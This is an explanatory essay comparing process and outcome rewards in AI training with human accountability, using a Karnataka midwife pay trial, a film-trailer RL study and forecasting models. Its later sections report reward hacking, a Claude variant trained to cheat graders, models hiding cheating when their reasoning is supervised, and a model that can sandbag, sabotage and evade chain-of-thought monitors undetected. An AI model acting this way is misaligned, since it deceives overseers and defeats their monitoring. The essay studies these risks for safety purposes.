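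Both contracts paid at most about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), a little over 15 per cent of a specialist doctor's salary. Output contracts paid providers more if fewer of their patients had pre-eclampsia (a disorder involving high blood pressure in pregnancy), sepsis or heavy bleeding after birth, and if no newborn died. For example, providers earned 850 rupees for each percentage point their rate of heavy bleeding was below 35 per cent. Input contracts paid 750 rupees for each percentage point above 65 per cent in the share of recommended childbirth care that providers gave, and similar amounts for four other kinds of care. The researchers measured care and health by interviewing 2,895 new mothers, so providers could not raise their scores by altering their records.

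Their economic model formalizes the intuition about beginners and experts. They assume that highly trained providers know how well each treatment works in their own circumstances, while less trained ones have mistaken beliefs. Under an input contract, these beliefs don't matter because everyone earns money by doing the same things. Under an output contract, each provider does what she thinks will work, so the highly trained ones should get better results.

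Heavy bleeding affected 36.5 per cent of patients in the group without performance pay. The input contract reduced this rate by 8.4 percentage points and the output contract by 7.4, and the gap between the two reductions could easily be chance. No other health outcome clearly improved.

Nearly 60 per cent of the providers had advanced training in obstetrics or a related field. With output contracts, these providers had bleeding rates 9 points lower than less qualified providers, and the contract made them more likely to say they had tried new strategies. With input contracts, the two groups did equally well.

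If the 9 points reflect a difference in how much the two groups improved, the average fall of 7.4 points among providers paid for results would mean a fall of roughly 11 points for highly qualified providers and 2 points for the others. The input contract produced a fall of about 8 points in both groups. Less qualified providers would therefore do better when paid for following guidelines, and highly qualified ones when paid for results, as the intuition predicts.

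But the 9-point difference is very uncertain. When Mohanan and colleagues allowed the effects of the contracts to vary with the clinics' facilities as well, they estimated a difference of 7.4 points with a standard error of 9.9. Highly qualified providers could have had anything from a 12-point disadvantage to a 27-point advantage. In the 2021 journal version, Mohanan and colleagues conclude only that these providers "may have performed better" under output contracts.

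Paying for results also had drawbacks. The average payment was 56,812 rupees under the output contract and 13,850 under the input contract, for about the same reduction in bleeding. The researchers caution that a less generous output contract might have worked as well. Providers with output contracts also gave mothers less advice about caring for newborns. Many had said beforehand that newborn deaths were especially hard to prevent, and they tended to blame these deaths on what happened at home, so they probably put their effort where they expected it to improve results. Providers who were paid to give the advice did not cut back on it. So there may be a reason to keep some weight on process even with experts.

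The trial compared people with different amounts of training rather than following the same people as they learned. Nobody had a hybrid contract or switched contracts partway through. The trial gives weak support for matching the weight on process to a person's skill, but it doesn't show how fast the weight should change.

### Fading out a step reward

Changing the weight partway is easier in AI training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, changed it while training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to edit film trailers. They made 716 training tasks from 43 films and 81 test tasks from six others. The model had to choose, order or trim shots, or make a "fine cut" by adding dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures. It had up to 100 turns per attempt, and in each turn it could use tools to inspect frames, measure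 sound or edit files.

The outcome reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the finished work. A program compared the chosen shots or their order with the real trailer, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the fine cuts. Trimming used both methods. For the step reward, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each turn +1 for real progress, 0 for routine work or −1 for a mistake, and the researchers averaged three such judgments.

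They combined the two rewards as advantages:

A = A_out + λA_proc

A_out is the usual GRPO advantage, which is the same for every turn in an attempt. A_proc is the number of standard deviations a turn's score is above or below the average for the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task. If an attempt has an outcome advantage of 0.8 and λ is 0.5, a turn one standard deviation above average gets a total advantage of 1.3. A turn two standard deviations below average gets −0.2, so training can discourage a bad turn within a good attempt.

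Zhao and colleagues trained one policy on outcomes alone and another with λ fixed at 0.5, each for 50 updates. For a third, they kept λ at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero over the next ten, using the formula

λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³

where u is the number of the update. The fade was quick at first, and by update 25 λ was only 0.06. The table gives average scores on the test tasks. The last row shows how often an attempt ran out of turns or text before the policy finished.

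| Task | Untrained | Outcome only | λ fixed | λ faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Truncated attempts | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With λ fixed, the process score kept rising during training, but the outcome score fell after update 30. By the end, the policy made an average of 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for the policy trained on outcomes alone. It kept gathering evidence and often did not hand in its work. Its score for choosing shots was almost the same as the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every shot.

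The scoring rules could lead to this. Discovering something useful in the footage scored +1, but saving a valid file scored nothing by itself. Suppose that at turn 30, six of eight attempts inspect new footage and score 1, while the other two write up their answers and score 0. The two finishing attempts get a process advantage of −1.62, which lowers their total by 0.81 when λ is 0.5. Unless finishing brings a large enough outcome advantage, training teaches the policy to keep inspecting footage, which is padding even though each inspection may be sensible on its own.

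The policy with the faded weight kept some of the useful habits. It looked at about 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the policy trained on outcomes alone, and wrote longer reasoning. But it finished far more often than the policy with the fixed weight.

### Why the longest task gained most

Almost nine tenths of the faded policy's overall gain over outcome-only training came from the fine cut, where its score was 45 per cent higher. Its average over the three shorter tasks was nearly the same as that of outcome-only training (0.568 against 0.559).

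Fine cuts took an average of 65 turns under outcome-only training, roughly twice as many as the other tasks. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, including any mistakes in a successful attempt. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this mattered more in fine cuts by having the process judge label the untrained model's turns. They then scored how mixed the positive and negative labels were in each attempt, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (an even split). Fine cuts averaged 0.65, and the other tasks between 0.30 and 0.39.

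This fits the idea that step rewards help most when an attempt contains both good and bad work. But the labels came from the same judge that supplied the step reward, so they aren't independent evidence of the turns' quality. The fine cut was also the task on which the untrained model scored lowest, and the only one scored entirely by a judge. A test with short and long versions of the same task would separate the effect of length from these other differences.

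The comparison depends on one training run per method. The researchers tested each finished policy four times, which reduces the effect of luck on its test results but doesn't show how different the policy would have been if they had trained it again. The rise in truncated attempts from 0.3 to 44.1 per cent is still large enough to take seriously, but the faded policy's overall lead of 0.034 over outcome-only training is much less certain.

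The faded run also started from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs shared the same early training and comparing them is fairer. But Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the weight after looking at the fixed run's training curves, so the same timing might not work for another model or task.

They also didn't try a smaller fixed weight. In the faded run, λ averaged about 0.22 over all 50 updates. If a constant λ of 0.22 did just as well, reducing the process reward would have been enough without a schedule.

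### Giving process more weight as accuracy rises

He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, use nearly the opposite rule for mathematics. They increase the process weight on problems that the policy can already solve. For right answers, the weight is

λ = α × share of attempts that are right

where α is a constant that sets the overall strength. The weight is low on hard problems so that the policy can try ideas that may not work. Once it can solve a problem reliably, a higher weight discourages mistakes and detours in its reasoning.

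A judge finds these mistakes partly from the policy's own remarks, such as "wait" or "I made a mistake", then looks back for where the error began. He et al. merge neighbouring steps with the same verdict into a longer passage. Correct passages in a right answer keep the advantage they would have had under an outcome reward, while mistaken passages have λ subtracted from theirs. The table shows the effect for groups of eight attempts, with α set to 1 for illustration.

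| Right attempts | λ | Correct passage in a right answer | Mistaken passage in a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +1.73 | +1.48 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −0.50 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

When the policy takes a wrong step but recovers and reaches the right answer, training still reinforces that step on hard problems and discourages it on easy ones. With these numbers, the change comes when the policy answers correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

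The weight depends on the problem, not directly on how long training has lasted. A difficult problem gets a low weight even if it first appears near the end of training, and an easy one gets a high weight even at the beginning. When every attempt fails, the weight is zero, so this part of the reward guides only a policy that already solves the problem some of the time.

With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.1 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks after 140 training steps, compared with 49.6 per cent for outcome-only training after 850. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 67.2 per cent after 214 steps, compared with 65.3 per cent after 400. Step counts understate the computation the method needs, because a separate language model has to read each solution several times. He and colleagues also chose which saved version of the smaller model to report partly on the basis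 of benchmark results.

More importantly, they did not compare the rising weight with a constant one. Removing the process reward for right answers lowered the smaller model's score on AIME 2024 from 33.1 to 30.0 per cent. This suggests that the reward was useful, but not that it should grow with accuracy. The benefit could have come from how they found mistakes or merged steps.

### How both schedules could be right

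The two designs use process scores for different purposes. In the video experiment, the step reward encouraged activity whether or not the attempt succeeded. The policy seems to have learned from it to look carefully at the footage, but then to keep looking when it should have finished. Gradually reducing the reward's weight limited how far the policy could raise its step score at the expense of the result.

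In He and colleagues' design, the process score for a right answer can only take credit away from mistaken passages. Adding correct steps earns nothing extra, because neighbouring correct steps count as one passage. The policy therefore has less to gain from padding, and a high weight late in training is less dangerous. The policy might still learn to hide its mistakes by no longer writing "wait", which the researchers try to prevent by treating the moment of correction as a correct step.

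Competitive swimmers also go back to working on their stroke once they can swim fast, because small faults then account for more of the time they can still save. This is compatible with the case for judging experts by results, because a coach can correct a fault that the swimmer recognises without making her copy a standard stroke. Similarly, the judge used by He and colleagues mostly checks for errors that the policy has already identified, and doesn't require a particular method.

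A developer could use both schedules in one training run. Early on, a step reward for exploration could help with long tasks and then fade. Later, a separate penalty for mistakes could grow on problems the policy usually solves. A single λ for every kind of process score would make this impossible.

### What should trigger a change?

The clearest reason to reduce the weight on process is that process scores are rising while outcome scores fall. To detect this, a developer needs a trustworthy outcome score on tasks outside the training set. The number of turns and the share of unfinished attempts can also help show how the policy is raising its process score. If both scores are rising, the developer has less reason to reduce the weight, even after long training.

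A process score near its ceiling can do more harm in training than in hospitals. A measure that every hospital passes may do little worse than waste time. In training, dividing by the standard deviation makes even tiny differences matter. If seven of eight attempts score 1 at some turn and the eighth scores 0.67 because one of the judge's three ratings was 0 instead of +1, the eighth gets a process advantage of −2.47, or −1.24 after multiplying by a λ of 0.5. A single doubtful rating then outweighs many ordinary differences in outcome, so it is better to remove a step score that is at its ceiling.

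The case for raising the weight on process is strongest when nearly all attempts at a problem are right but some are plainly better reasoned than others. The agent can then learn little more from the outcome reward. Before raising the weight, a developer should check that people who read the solutions without seeing their scores prefer the ones that the process judge scores higher.

To choose between schedules, researchers would need to compare fixed, falling and rising weights with the same average λ, and repeat each training run several times. They should include an outcome-only policy and test both short and long tasks. For people, a similar trial could pay some newly qualified midwives for following guidelines for two years and switch others to pay for results after the first year. Comparing the two groups in the second year would test whether the weight should change as people learn,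 which neither Medicare's programme nor the trial in Karnataka could do.

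## How does training a model differ from holding a person accountable?

People who expect to be judged change what they do before any judgment arrives. Training changes a policy only after its behavior has been scored, by making high-scoring behavior more likely, and it works even if the policy has no information about the scoring rule. Some findings about people depend on their expecting to be judged, so those findings are a poor guide to how rewards affect a model.

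### Anticipation and reinforcement

Most experiments on process accountability lasted a single session. Participants heard how the researchers would judge them and then did the task, so the instructions worked mainly through what people expected. A new reward formula, by contrast, changes a policy's behavior only after the training program has used it to score some rollouts. The laboratory findings therefore apply least well to training a model. The forecasting tournament is a better comparison because people received scores for ten months, though its results don't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of expecting them.

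Expecting to be held accountable also gives people feelings, such as reassurance, respect or a sense of unfairness, which have no evident role in how a training program adjusts parameters. A policy doesn't need protection from bad luck. Conflicting standards put strain on people, but that is not a reason to avoid a combined reward when training a model. Conflicting scores can still cause harm, but only if their total favours the wrong behaviour.

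The lesson about conformity is also weaker for models. People may follow a rule because it is easy to defend, whereas a step reward makes a policy more rigid only if the scorer marks down departures from the rule. A developer can check for this before training by having the scorer grade sound but unusual solutions.

People can also leave, and part of the benefit of Washington's teacher ratings may have come from replacing weak teachers. The nearest equivalent in training is to discard a run or choose another saved version of the model, and neither depends on how the policy responds to the reward.

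The contrast is less sharp for a model that can recognise signs of grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary from September 2026, describes a version of Claude that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained on badly designed tasks. It cheated on graded tasks but behaved like the ordinary version elsewhere. The researchers could get it to do harmful things it otherwise refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. A model can therefore respond to the prospect of grading, somewhat as a person does, if training has linked signs of a grader to particular behaviour.

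It is unclear how often ordinary training produces a general tendency to aim at the grader's approval. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misaligned AI, developed a test for this with OpenAI. The researchers took versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and trained them on invented documents describing the preferences of the grader and of another authority, such as the law. They measured whose preferences the model followed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an openly documented model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Until such measurements exist for a particular model, a developer has little reason to assume that the model will act like an employee trying to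 impress a manager.

### Keeping the scoring rule secret

Tournament forecasters did not know exactly which behaviours counted towards their process score, so anyone who wanted to exploit it had to guess. Each forecaster received only about ten process scores in the season, and each score covered many kinds of work, so she had little chance of learning which habit had raised it.

Secrecy can keep people from gaming a score for a while, but it gives little protection in training, where repeated sampling can uncover what the scorer rewards. Suppose that one attempt in 200 ends with a line declaring the answer "verified", and that the scorer overrates such lines. With 512 attempts in each round, as in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiment, the line would appear two or three times in an average round, and at least once in 92 per cent of rounds. Each time, GRPO would compare the attempt with seven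 others at the same problem. If the line raised the score, training would make it more common, and the next round would contain more examples to reinforce.

People can also think better when they don't know their evaluator's views, because they tend to look for a broadly defensible answer. Hiding the scorer's preferences from a policy doesn't have this effect, because training fits the policy to those preferences anyway. To get the same effect, a developer could vary the scorer. Suppose one judge gives optimistic analyses 1 and pessimistic ones 0, another does the reverse, and both give balanced analyses 0.7. Either judge alone would train the policy to be one-sided. If training uses a randomly chosen judge for each task, one-sided analyses average 0.5 and balanced ones 0.7.

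Training also optimises a score far harder than monthly feedback does. A forecaster may not bother with a trick that earns two extra points, but training keeps reinforcing any behaviour that scores better than the alternatives. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that catches cheating early in training may miss it later, because penalising the cheating it detects can teach the model to cheat in other ways. Their remedy, which has no human equivalent, is to confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that the developer later removes. This also prevented some undetected cheating, though only in small models with simple monitors. The tournament's hybrid forecasters stayed accurate while working for a process score for ten months, but this is weak evidence that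 a model in training would do the same.

### Models trained to forecast real events

The closest machine counterpart to the tournament is a language model trained on the accuracy of its forecasts. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a random date before it closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was

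R = −(p − y)²

where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared error here is half the tournament's Brier score. Later runs added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question once, in order of date, because repeating questions would have let it learn the answers.

The table shows results on 1,265 later questions, with the Brier scores doubled to match the tournament's scale. Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

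| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.430 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.380 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.384 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.302 | 0.043 |

Outcome rewards closed nearly two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market, and the ReMax version was significantly more accurate than o1, a larger model that is now old. The market was still much better than any of the models. These scores aren't comparable with the tournament's because the questions were different.

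The experiment also shows how an incentive that works for people can fail in training. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). GRPO can undo this incentive by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

In this example, an event is 90 per cent likely, and a group has four rollouts, two forecasting 90 per cent and two forecasting 100 per cent. The table shows the advantage of a 100 per cent forecast, with and without the division.

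| Result | How often | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 90% | +0.005 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 10% | −0.095 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.005 | +0.8 |

Without the division, saying 100 per cent scores slightly worse on average than saying 90 per cent, as it should, because the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gains. The division makes gains and losses the same size, so the overconfident forecast wins, since it usually scores better. A person who understood the Brier score would still say 90 per cent, but training adjusts the model according to the advantages, which favour saying 100 per cent.

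Under ordinary GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90, and many were exactly 0 or 100 per cent. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the figure fell to 7.9 per cent. ReMax also avoids the division. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. That may sometimes be true, but the way advantages are calculated could produce such forecasts even when the model does both properly.

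Forecasting also makes luck harder to remove. A developer can make more attempts at a mathematics problem to better estimate which method works, but every attempt at a forecasting question is scored against the same result. If something with a 10 per cent chance happens, training favours the rollouts that called it 40 per cent likely over those that correctly said 10, and 800 rollouts would be as misleading as eight. Only more questions can average out this luck. A forecaster who loses on a long shot can recognise bad luck and keep her method, but an outcome reward does not adjust for it. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a single result can lead a model to produce reasoning that rationalises it.

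Forecasting is therefore a promising use for a process score. A competent reader can tell whether a forecast started from a sensible base rate without knowing the outcome, so her rating adds information that the outcome doesn't contain. Outcome accountability alone was enough to keep individual forecasters accurate in the tournament, but this doesn't show that an outcome reward alone is enough when training a model.

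Newer systems would make the tournament's process score easy to copy. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents that search for information before they forecast. It uses the same squared-error reward once the real events are settled, and the agents' forecasts improved over successive days of training. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) lets researchers replay past events and collect forecasts at several dates. Its main tests allow up to 400 tool calls per forecast. A developer could count these agents' searches, sources and revisions, much as the tournament's researchers counted news clicks, links and updates. But an agent with 400 calls could pad these counts far more easily than a volunteer could.

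Turtel and colleagues included a small process score. To keep training stable, they subtracted reward for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations. Their scorer could also add a bonus for the quality of the explanation in the model's reasoning. This makes the design partly hybrid, but they didn't report the bonus's separate effect. For a proper counterpart to the tournament, researchers would train the same model with and without a score for its reasons, then compare the two versions' accuracy and how much their explanations helped other forecasters.

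### Reasoning as evidence

Scoring people's explanations in the tournament made other forecasters more likely to use them. A reasoning model also writes out its working before it answers, in a chain of thought that developers check for misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

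*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a model's written reasoning can reveal more than its answer because it may contain things that training has discouraged in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that strong, direct supervision of a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving.

A weighted sum shows how this could happen. Suppose passing a test earns 1 point and reasoning that doesn't mention cheating earns another. An honest attempt that fails the test earns 1, and so does an attempt that passes by cheating and admits it in the reasoning. An attempt that passes by cheating and doesn't mention it earns 2, so training favours hiding the cheating, even though the process score was meant to discourage it.

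Human accountability has a similar weakness, since an employee can write a respectable justification for a decision she made on other grounds. But her evaluators never had access to her private thoughts, so asking for a justification gives them more information than they had before. A developer who rewards the appearance of a model's reasoning may end up with less information than before. This weakens the best argument from the tournament for judging both method and accuracy, which was that doing so produced more useful explanations without measurably reducing individual accuracy. Judging a model on both could make it harder to monitor, and an accuracy score wouldn't show that.

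OpenAI's stated practice follows from this concern. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* published guidelines for the evidence developers should assemble before continuing a major reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Such a rule takes care to follow, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic, another AI developer, for mistakenly putting training pressure on its models' reasoning.

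Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in Astra's reasoning, and other tests indicated that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is evidence that Astra could evade monitors under adversarial conditions, but not that it usually does.

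Rewarded reasoning may not have caused the decline. Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that can do more of its computation without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about the architecture's effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write, both indirect signs that a model will be hard to monitor. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control.

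Earlier results were more reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that reinforcement learning with checkable answers had reduced models' control over their reasoning more than tenfold. Previous OpenAI work had found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. The effect probably depends on the model and the kind of training, so a developer has to keep measuring monitorability even if no grader ever reads the reasoning.

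A monitor can even miss more violations when it reads the reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British government test in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in records of another's actions. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, and in other researchers' tests the reasoning revealed problems that the actions didn't. But a plausible explanation can evidently lead a monitor to dismiss a real violation. The tournament's readers faced less of this risk, because the people writing to them had no misconduct to explain away.

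### What a process reward could safely score

There is a reasonable case for rewarding some kinds of reasoning. Text that no grader reads can deteriorate by itself. When Turtel and colleagues trained a forecaster with modified GRPO and no penalties for bad text, it began switching between English and Chinese and leaving sentences unfinished. Rewarding answers alone can also produce misleading reasoning. Exame describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints towards wrong answers and rewarded them for choosing those answers. The models often wrote false justifications that did not mention the hints.

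The case for rewarding a model's reasoning steps is strongest when a program can verify them, as in Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, because the model can't pass just by sounding careful. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI accepted that directly optimising the reasoning might improve performance in the short run, and hoped that researchers would find a way to do so without teaching models to hide their intentions. OpenAI still recommended against strong pressure for now. That seems right for a capable agent whose reasoning people need to monitor. Monitoring matters little for a small model that only solves school mathematics, so developers can reasonably choose whichever method makes it more accurate.

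A developer can resolve much of the disagreement by specifying what the process score covers. The tournament's score covered visible actions and explanations written for readers, but not private thought.

| What the reward scores | Counterpart in the tournament | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | None | The model conceals what monitors need to see |
| Visible actions | Forecast updates, links and news clicks | Padding |
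| Final explanation | Key comments | Persuasive reasons that misrepresent how the model reached its answer |

Scoring is easiest to justify for visible actions, because a program can often check what they achieved, such as whether a search found a relevant document. Padding is still a danger, as the film-trailer experiment showed.

Scoring a final explanation should also sacrifice less evidence than scoring private reasoning. The study reported by The Decoder gave models instructions about what to write, such as answering a genetics question without the word "chromosome". Most models followed such instructions less than 10 per cent of the time in their reasoning but 38 to 69 per cent of the time in their final output, so a monitor should already treat the output as something the model can shape. Astra's greater control over its reasoning makes this difference less dependable. Training on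 explanations could also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both.

The score for an explanation should depend on whether it helps a reader, not on whether she likes it. The tournament's researchers measured helpfulness by checking whether readers' forecasts improved, and a developer could use the same measure as a reward. If an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 30 per cent to 60, her Brier score improves by 0.18 on average when the true chance is 60 per cent, but worsens by 0.30 when the true chance is 20 per cent. A persuasive but misleading explanation therefore loses reward.

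Such a reward could train a model to write explanations that improve other people's forecasts, but it wouldn't train the model to describe accurately how it reached its own. For example, a model might base its forecast on a pattern in the headlines but give the reader a sound historical argument. The argument would help the reader, but someone investigating the model would learn nothing about the pattern from it.

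A developer can investigate separately by asking the model follow-up questions. OpenAI found in earlier work that monitoring the reasoning a model writes in response to such questions can further improve monitorability. This questioning resembles the interviews in the experiments on process accountability, except that those interviews were meant to influence people who expected them. The developer should keep the model's answers out of the reward so that training doesn't teach it which answers satisfy the interviewer.
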